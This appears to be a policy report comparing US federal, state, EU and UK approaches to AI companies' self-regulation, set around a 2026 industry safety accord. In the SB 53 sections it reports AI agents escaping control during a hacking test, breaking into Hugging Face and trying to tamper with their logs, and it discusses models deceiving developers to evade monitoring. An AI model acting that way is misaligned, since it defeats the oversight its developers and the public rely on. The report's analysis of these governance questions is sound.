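| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | *Aim* to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

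The Biden White House set up no system to monitor the 2023 commitments, so even a few dates in the newer commitments are an improvement. Journalists can ask whether a company has an auditor on 1 January and which firm it hired. The commitment to a board meeting is weaker because each company only "will aim to" hold one, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

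It is a little odd that companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, since an auditor who started at once might have only the company's existing framework to check it against. This order could help if auditors get to comment on the standards while the companies are still writing them. But a board committee that meets by 31 January will be reviewing controls that are only just in place, so it can do little more than confirm that the team, the auditor and the standards exist.

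The accord doesn't specify when auditors must finish, as Stan observed, so a company could hire one in December and receive its first report a year later, after releasing several new models. It also doesn't define "independent", or specify how much of a company's systems an auditor may see or what the minimum standards must contain. The companies choose their own auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the trial there. There are only about four weeks between the meeting and the deadline, and few organisations can test advanced models for weapons risks, so some companies may hire a general auditing firm that is better at checking paperwork than models.

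### What government testers can do

CAISI, the federal government's testing centre, examines models under voluntary agreements with their developers, so the government doesn't depend entirely on what companies tell it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. They agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, though Microsoft has not agreed to the accord.

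CAISI has no power to stop a release. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and doesn't regulate companies. If CAISI gets a bad result, it can tell the developer and warn the rest of the government. This can work well when the developer wants to fix the problem. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out online tasks for users, and that it had fixed them within one business day. But it is easier to cooperate on a one-day fix than it would be if CAISI found a finished model too dangerous to sell and the company disagreed.

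The government would then have to use some other power. It has export controls, which interrupted the sale of Anthropic's models in June, and as a large customer it can refuse to buy. Trump has argued that "we already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". None of these powers comes with a standard, set in advance, for which test results would lead the government to act, so a company can't plan around them and the public can't tell whether officials have applied the powers consistently.

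Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, supports the testing but wants it written into law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying he was glad the administration was "doing some of this informally" and wanted "a little more process around it". Under a law, a company couldn't end the testing by withdrawing its consent, and a later administration couldn't quietly drop it.

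Officials have also given their own view of at least one danger. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. At the 3 December meeting, the task force and the companies repeated "the government's assessment" that recent discoveries of this kind "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". It is unclear how much that assessment relied on the companies' analysis.

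### The bills in Congress

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The main safety proposals differ in how much they would leave to the companies' own reviews.

| Proposal | What it would do | Where it stood in September 2026 |
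|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan (House) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risks; override state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced, without enough support to pass |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (Senate) | Have the Energy Department test advanced models, including for loss of control | Sponsors pressing for a vote |
| Warner (Senate) | Create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release | Blocked on 29 September |
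| Lieu–Moran (House) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Sponsors seeking support |
| Draft by Senate negotiators | Put a duty of care on AI companies; let the government block unsafe models; override state AI laws | Talks stalled |

The Obernolte–Trahan bill comes closest to the existing voluntary system because companies would still write their own frameworks. They would have to publish them, which would mainly affect developers that haven't already done so. When the bill's sponsors circulated a draft in June, a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Some Democrats also disliked its three-year override of state laws.

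The Hawley–Blumenthal and Warner bills would let officials examine a model themselves. The Warner bill's 45 days would give them time to find a problem before the public had access, though access alone would not let them block a release. The Senate negotiators' draft went furthest. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described it as combining a power to block models, which safety campaigners wanted, with an override of state laws, which the industry wanted. Such a bargain can attract both sides, but either side can also reject it because of what the other would gain.

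The talks on a Senate AI safety bill involved Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, and two Republicans, John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far it should go. The bill was still the most likely route to an AI safety law that year.

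On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). His objection proves little about how much support the bill had, since it would have failed even if the other 99 senators had been in favour. Cruz was also negotiating a rival bill, which gave him a reason to object regardless of the accord.

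### China, complexity and regulatory capture

On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The policy's supporters mainly cite competition with China. Two weeks before the signing, Johnson argued that companies "can self-police" and that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China".

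A moratorium would probably have that effect if China didn't join it, but none of the five proposals in the table would impose one. The effect of a shorter delay depends on what it delays. If the Warner bill's 45 days began only when a model was otherwise ready, each release would come about six weeks later than planned. The delays wouldn't add up as long as the company could use the model internally to build the next one. Anthropic recently put off training its next model by six weeks voluntarily.

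A rule that stops a company from using a new model to build its successor causes more delay than a short inspection before release, because each wait pushes back everything that follows. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days at that point, which would add up to 240 to 360 days over four generations of models. Competition with China is a stronger objection to his proposal than to a short inspection, but how strong depends on the size of the American lead. Trump said on the day of the accord that the US was "leading by a lot", and if so, it has room for some delay.

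Trump also argued that outsiders would struggle to examine the models because "they're very complex". This is a fair objection to inspectors who know little about AI, but it applies equally to the external auditors that the accord requires. Johnson made a related point about legislation, telling reporters that technical progress had made the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete. A law that fixed particular tests could become outdated, but this would be less of a problem for a law that required companies to keep an approved framework up to date, as Braithwaite proposed for other industries.

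Sacks has warned of regulatory capture, arguing that large companies can easily pay the fixed costs of compliance while small ones struggle to, so a law would protect the leading developers from competition. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $40 million would spend half. This is a good argument against a law that covers all developers, but a much weaker one against a law that covers only developers of the most capable models, as the Obernolte–Trahan bill does by applying to "large frontier developers". Some safety advocates would oppose exempting other developers because they worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

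Voluntary commitments raise the same suspicion of capture. Zuckerberg drafted the accord and Huang recruited signatories, and it requires the companies to meet standards they set themselves. If capture means that an industry gets the oversight it prefers, the accord is at least as good an example as a law that large companies can afford to follow. Its one advantage over such a law in this respect is that small companies don't have to follow it.

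On 16 September, before the accord existed, twenty organisations made the case against self-regulation in a letter to Thune and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories included groups that work mainly on AI risks, but also Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies.

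The letter acknowledged that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency but argued that such transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. It said voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It called for enforceable government standards and compulsory independent audits, and asked Congress to leave states free to go further than federal law.

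The accord partly met one of these requests. The companies agreed to audits, but they can still choose the auditor and end the arrangement. The accord did not address the other two requests. The letter's strongest evidence was that summer's series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. The *New York Times* added to this evidence on the day of the signing, reporting that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, the accord's internal safety teams won't help much unless executives listen to them. The board committee is supposed to deal with this problem, but how well it can do so depends largely on whether staff can reach it without going through those executives.

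Another critic, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called for "robust legal liability" and regulation, arguing that the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, was more sympathetic to the accord, which he saw as an attempt to leave companies the freedom they need to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expected the harm from incidents to grow as models improve.

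### Companies that ask for laws

Several of the companies have asked for binding rules. Amodei called for oversight and a slower pace of development on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. The companies appealed publicly again on 30 November, two months after the accord, and VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected these appeals in *AI leaders beg*.

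Amodei's proposal was the most detailed. He suggested that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. The government would gain the authority to block a model's training or release. He argued that only a law could make every company comply.

Altman and Greg Brockman, who had signed the accord for OpenAI, argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and for requiring companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation".

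A careful company has a reason to want a law, because a law would also slow its competitors. Anthropic no longer promises to pause unilaterally and now wants the government to be able to impose a pause. Those positions are consistent if its worry really is about competitors.

Sacks didn't accept this explanation and called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He objected that the rules would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are now building. The strength of that objection depends on whether the rules would cover those models, and Amodei's essay was about frontier development. But the suspicion of regulatory capture has some basis. Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require, so the law would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

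On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Some safety campaigners judged it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have required no licence for evaluators, allowed the government to block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the part on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

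The draft is better evidence of what Anthropic would accept than the company's public appeals are, because a legislator could introduce the draft text. A company risks little by asking for a strict law when the president opposes one and Congress is deadlocked, and it could do so while privately hoping for no law. Amodei's essay six weeks later sounded tougher because it called for a power to block training. But "authority to block" could mean that an official may refuse permission or that an official must first persuade a judge. A developer that disagreed with the government about its model would much prefer the second, because the government would have to prove in court that disaster was close.

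### Did the accord delay a law?

If the accord took the place of a law, Congress should have been moving towards one beforehand and slowed down afterwards. Part of this can be checked against the timeline.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Obernolte–Trahan draft reported |
| 10 September | Bipartisan Senate bill expected as early as the following week |
| 11 September | Senate negotiators reported to disagree over how far the bill should go |
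| 12 September | Amodei calls for oversight and a slower pace |
| 14 September | Trump posts that AI needs no guardrail except a strong president |
| 15 September | Johnson says that he and Trump are summoning AI leaders; Senate leaders doubt that a bill will get a vote |
| 16 September | Twenty organisations ask the Senate for binding standards |
| 29 September, 4:43 am | Semafor reports that the Senate talks are at a standstill |
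| 29 September, later | Companies sign the accord; Cruz blocks Warner's bill |
| 4 October | Trump announces the task force |
| 16 October | Politico publishes Anthropic's draft bill |
| 3 November | Midterm elections |
| 30 November | Companies appeal again for rules |
| 3 December | Task force and companies agree the first deadlines |

The Senate talks had already stalled before the signing. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published the morning of the signing, reports that Cruz and Klobuchar both ruled out committee action before the election. Cruz explained that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and said this frustrated him. Any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

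Legislation had shown signs of trouble well before that. On 15 September John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, said he didn't see a solution "to the point that it's going to have a vote", and Thune wasn't sure that his own bill would make any progress. Trump had called concern about AI a "hoax". Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so his opposition may have been a bigger obstacle than anything the companies promised. Duball described the accord as a stopgap for legislation that Trump opposed and Congress was deadlocked over.

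The accord was signed too late to have caused the standstill that Semafor reported that morning, but the prospect of an accord could have contributed to it. Johnson had announced the White House meeting two weeks earlier, so senators who expected the companies to offer something there had a reason to wait. But the disagreements in the Senate were public by 11 September, before Johnson's announcement and Amodei's essay, so they can't have started with the meeting.

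Congress's later inaction is also weak evidence that the accord delayed legislation. Warner expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November, so it would not have acted in October even without the accord. That leaves about a month before VandeHei and Allen reported in early December that there were still "no new laws", and bills often take longer than that even when nobody is trying to stop them. Better evidence of delay would be a senator who supported a bill in early September and later cited the accord as a reason to hold off. The reasons senators gave in September were disagreement between the parties and a shortage of time.

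So legislation was most likely stalled already. This fits Lyon's account of voluntary agreements, in which governments settle for promises when a stronger measure is politically impossible, better than the idea that companies made promises to prevent a law that was about to pass. But Lyon had in mind a government that wants a stronger measure and can't get one, and in this case the president was among those blocking it.

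Companies could still have hoped to make a law even less likely. In the earlier invented example, a voluntary step cost a company 10 and a law would have cost it 50. If the chance of a law was only 10%, removing that chance would save the company just 5 on average, so the step wouldn't be worth taking for that reason alone. A promise that cost only 2, because the company was already doing most of what it promised, would be worth making. The accord looks more like that promise, at least for companies that already had safety teams and outside testers. Companies may also have wanted to calm voters before the election or to please Trump, who called the document "a form of protection" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*).

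The accord may matter more for what Congress does next, and it could make legislation easier or harder to pass. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, said in September that regulation should start with the industry working out how to regulate itself, and that Congress "could codify some of" the results. For someone with that view, the four layers are a first draft of a law, and companies that already comply would have little reason to oppose it. In other industries, company announcements have increased public support for laws of that kind. But a stricter law, such as one that lets the government block releases, could become harder to pass if legislators think the accord is working.

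The new deadlines also give Congress a reason to wait. The lame-duck session that Cruz mentioned ends when the new Congress meets on 3 January, three days after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors. A senator who wants to see even one audit before voting will have to vote in the next Congress, where any bill that hasn't passed must be reintroduced.

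## How US states, the EU and the UK treat companies' own reviews

While Congress debated its bills, California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the same companies and lets them show compliance by following a voluntary code. Britain has no comparable law and tests models with the developers' agreement. These governments use much the same company documents, but they differ in who may check them and what happens to a company that doesn't follow them.

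### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest law of its kind in force in the United States.

In *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature credited the major developers with making published frameworks "an industry best practice", but found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. California therefore accepted the form of the companies' reviews but did not leave them voluntary.

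The act covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders can often only estimate how much computing a company used. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above the threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The estimates probably miss some models, since Anthropic has also published a framework for complying with the law.

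A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The act lets each company decide how to address these topics. An analysis written for the California State Assembly noted that an earlier draft of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. In the final act, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

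With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outsiders were involved. A system card containing this information is enough, so a careful company can comply with a document it was already publishing. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the company specifies.

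The penalties are the main change from a voluntary system. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Grossman's and Milgrom's models of disclosure assumed that companies can withhold facts but can't misreport them, and SB 53 makes that assumption more realistic. A company must also describe and justify what it redacts and keep the full text for five years, which makes gaps easier to notice.

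The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. If the state caught one violation in five, that fine would deter only violations worth less than $200,000 to the company. Delaying a major model by a week could easily cost more than that. The embarrassment of losing a case might matter more than the money, at least for a company that markets itself as careful.

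SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its framework, but the company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model under the new wording and publish the change afterwards. No official has to approve either version, whereas in Braithwaite's scheme of enforced self-regulation, the state approves each company's rules before enforcing them.

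SB 53 has stronger provisions for whistleblowers. It bars developers from punishing employees who work on the risk of serious incidents for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

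Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. This gives staff a route to directors that the Joint Commitment lacks. But these protections cover only employees responsible for handling such risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

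### "Trust but verify"

Supporters describe this approach as "trust but verify". The phrase comes from a report on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the successor bill, SB 53, presented it as an application of that report in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind the law. Regulating too early could lock in rules that don't work, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and later laws can be based on the evidence.

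The arrangement provides much more fully for trusting developers than for verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and summaries, but the act doesn't give it power to inspect a developer or test a model. The attorney general can investigate, but usually only with some reason to suspect a violation. Both offices also need staff who can judge the technical claims, and such people are scarce. One contributor to the Carnegie study has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

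### The incident that California didn't have to hear about

The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of SB 53, which requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act defines four kinds of incident. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Two others, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they lead to death or injury, so a developer would not have to report stolen weights unless somebody was hurt as a result.

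The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agency later explained that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable in general, but this incident was unusual. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, called it the first known autonomous cyber incident caused by systems that were not yet public.

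Arnold and Llerena went through the fourth definition in July and found doubt at every step. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had only used every available means to finish the task. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The case for deception became stronger in late August, after the hearing, when METR's investigators reported that the agents had tried to tamper with their logs, but this doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk increased.

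Even if the incident had been reportable, the law would have required OpenAI to tell the state far less than it told the public in its own account. A report must include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the company was using the model internally. The state keeps individual reports out of the public record and will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027.

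Arnold and Llerena suggest basing the duty on how much an event would change the government's understanding of the risks, rather than on how much harm it did. They also warn that a company has a reason to look less hard for risks if it must report the results of its risk assessments but no law sets a minimum standard for them. SB 53's summaries of internal risk assessments have this weakness.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the break-in. As the bill's author and a candidate for Congress at the time, he isn't neutral, but the bill did require yearly outside audits and the ability to shut models down. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. After the break-in, it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

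Enforcement has barely begun. More than seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta had told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The xAI investigation concerned sexual images made without people's consent, not catastrophic risk.

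California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, the day the companies signed the Joint Commitment. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models, alongside wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law. The inquiry could lead to a case under SB 53, a case under another law, or no case. There is no sign yet of a fine under SB 53.

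The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded to the incident. The subpoena could still cover both questions. If OpenAI's framework contained a promise about either, the state could compare that promise with the company's internal records.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York and Illinois copied most of California's law. DLA Piper (2026) found the three laws very similar in scope and substance, with the prominent exception of Illinois's audit requirement. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimated the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so together they could set something close to a national standard.

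New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. But it defines an incident the same way, so New York would probably not have heard about the Hugging Face break-in any sooner. According to CSIS, the original bill also required outside evaluation and protected whistleblowers. Legislators removed the evaluation requirement after fierce opposition, and the final law also omits the whistleblower protections.

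Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Under the act, developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which no other state had required (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act also expands companies' internal whistleblowing duties (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

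The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The developer also hires the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat. Still, the auditor could look at internal records, while a journalist or a campaign group has to guess from what the company publishes.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement doesn't start until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins. The companies that signed the Joint Commitment have agreed to engage an auditor by the end of 2026, a year before the requirement starts. Their promise looks useful but easy to make, because Illinois had already passed its law when they signed, and any signatory it covers would have needed an auditor anyway.

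Colorado's 2024 AI law rewarded voluntary practice differently, by giving companies a legal defence if they had found and fixed the violation and followed a recognised risk standard, such as the voluntary one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The law covered automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, not the most capable models. Colorado's 2026 rewrite appears to have dropped both the defence and the broad duty of care it accompanied.

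A defence is useful only if the company might otherwise be liable, and Colorado's legislature seems to have removed much of that liability. If so, the change is poor evidence that the state lost faith in voluntary standards, though it would still leave companies with less reason to follow the standard. The influence of a voluntary standard can depend heavily on whether the law rewards companies for using it.

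Congress could override much of the states' AI legislation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Obernolte–Trahan bill would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. So far the states have kept legislating.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European AI Office can add smaller models that pose similar risks. CSIS cites estimates that about fifteen models fell between the two thresholds in May 2026.

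Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act describes these duties broadly, so the EU had independent experts draft a Code of Practice with the details, after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet these duties.

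A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the act. The AI Office then mainly checks whether the company is doing what the code requires, which is more predictable than arguing over what "assess and mitigate" means. The European Commission, which includes the office, must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. A signatory can still be in breach of the act, for instance if it ignores the code.

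A company that doesn't sign the voluntary code has to show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties. The Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the code's and explain any gaps, which makes the code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. The Commission has also warned non-signers to expect more requests for information.

Most leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to other parts, especially those on copyright.

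xAI's choice makes Meta's more revealing. A company that disliked the copyright rules could still have signed the safety chapter alone, and Meta didn't. Yet in 2026 Mark Zuckerberg drafted the Joint Commitment, which also calls for risk controls and outside checks. One obvious difference is that European officials can hold a signatory to the code, while nobody has the job of enforcing the Joint Commitment. Meta may also simply have preferred a one-page text to a long and detailed one.

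The code is stricter on outside evaluation than the act, which accepts internal tests. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Industry representatives complained that this exceeded the act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for companies that can't find evaluators could apply often, because few organisations can test for weapons risks and the busiest ones may have to turn work down.

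The code also uses a lower bar for incidents.

| Type of incident | Deadline for reporting under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

An attack like the one on Hugging Face looks much more like a serious cybersecurity breach than like anything on California's list, so a signatory would probably have to report it within five days. A signatory could argue otherwise, because the model that did most of the damage was an unreleased prototype and the act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market.

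The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

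With these powers, officials don't have to accept a developer's review. If they find it inadequate, they can run their own assessment. How often they will do so is unclear, because the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months and faces the same shortage of experts as everyone else.

### Britain's testing by agreement

British officials at UK AISI also check companies' work, but only with the companies' permission, because UK AISI has no legal right to see a model before release. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it has not passed them since taking office.

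On the first Saturday of December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), told the Doha Forum that developers should open their models to independent testing before release. Lin (2026), in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, reports that she addressed companies from Silicon Valley to Shanghai. Her reason was that "released models cannot be recalled", as quoted in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026).

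Metreweli compared such testing with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She also contrasted the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year with UK AISI's budget of £80 million. However, a testing institute doesn't need to grow in step with spending on data centres. Her proposal would cover models that anyone can download. Testing before release matters most for these models because a developer can't withdraw them if someone finds a danger later.

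The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. His main reason was that Britain might pass a law and then lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also argued that much of the race is between the United States and China, so Britain could end up with rules but nobody to regulate.

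Metreweli and Reynolds disagree less than they seem to. Metreweli wanted testing to become the norm, which doesn't necessarily require a statute, and Reynolds objected to a legal duty, not to testing. But aircraft and medicines are weak support for relying on a norm, because regulators in both fields can refuse approval.

Reynolds's worry about access has some basis. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and a developer facing a slow approval process might launch there last or not at all. But several developers already let UK AISI test their models, so requiring them to do so would add little burden. A power to delay or block a release would be a serious burden. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs Parliament's business committee, argues that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain, no matter who makes it.

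Britain can lose access to AI models without passing any law. CSIS reports that the export-control directive of 12 June 2026 barred people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's newest models. Good relations with the developers would not have prevented this, because the US government made the decision.

Officials also fear that UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. Developers may be willing to show unfinished work to a laboratory that can't punish them, but share less if its findings could lead to a fine. The American nuclear industry dealt with a similar problem by keeping its peer inspectors separate from the federal regulator. Britain could do the same with UK AISI, though companies would still worry about what its testers told the regulator.

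This fear gives developers influence over British law even without lobbying. The government values the access they voluntarily provide, and they could withdraw it, so it has a reason not to legislate. Of the three responses, Britain's comes closest to substituting a voluntary commitment for a law. But the government runs its own tests, so it relies on the companies' continued willingness to be tested rather than, strictly, on their own reviews.

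The prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead wants an international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common technical standards, transparency and independent verification. He has kept open the option of acting at home before those talks finish. Until he does, companies can legally refuse a British test.

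### A trial run for law, or a low bar made official

Whether these laws improve on the voluntary system depends partly on how much they add to it.

| Place | How the law treats the company's own framework | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California | The company writes, publishes and must follow it | Not required, but the company must disclose how far it used outsiders |
| New York | Much the same | Not required |
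| Illinois | Much the same | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| EU | The company must meet legal duties, and can use the code to show that it does | Required by the code, with exceptions; officials can also test models |
| UK | No law on frameworks | Government tests, if the company agrees |

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford argued during the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that voluntary practice prepares the way for law. Individual companies try out a practice, others adopt it, and governments turn it into broader commitments. Testing a practice first also shows legislators that it is workable. If too few companies follow it, legislators can make it compulsory and add to it. Wildeford's example was aviation, where airlines' voluntary standards later became the basis of federal rules.

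SB 53 followed this path closely, and California made frameworks compulsory only two years after Anthropic published its first. The same process took aviation decades, and Wildeford worried that AI might move too fast for it.

Courts can also give voluntary practices legal force. A judge deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what similar companies do. Wildeford points out that once most developers test for weapons risks, a developer that skips the tests may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. This could happen even in a state with no AI law, although a court usually considers the question only after someone has been harmed.

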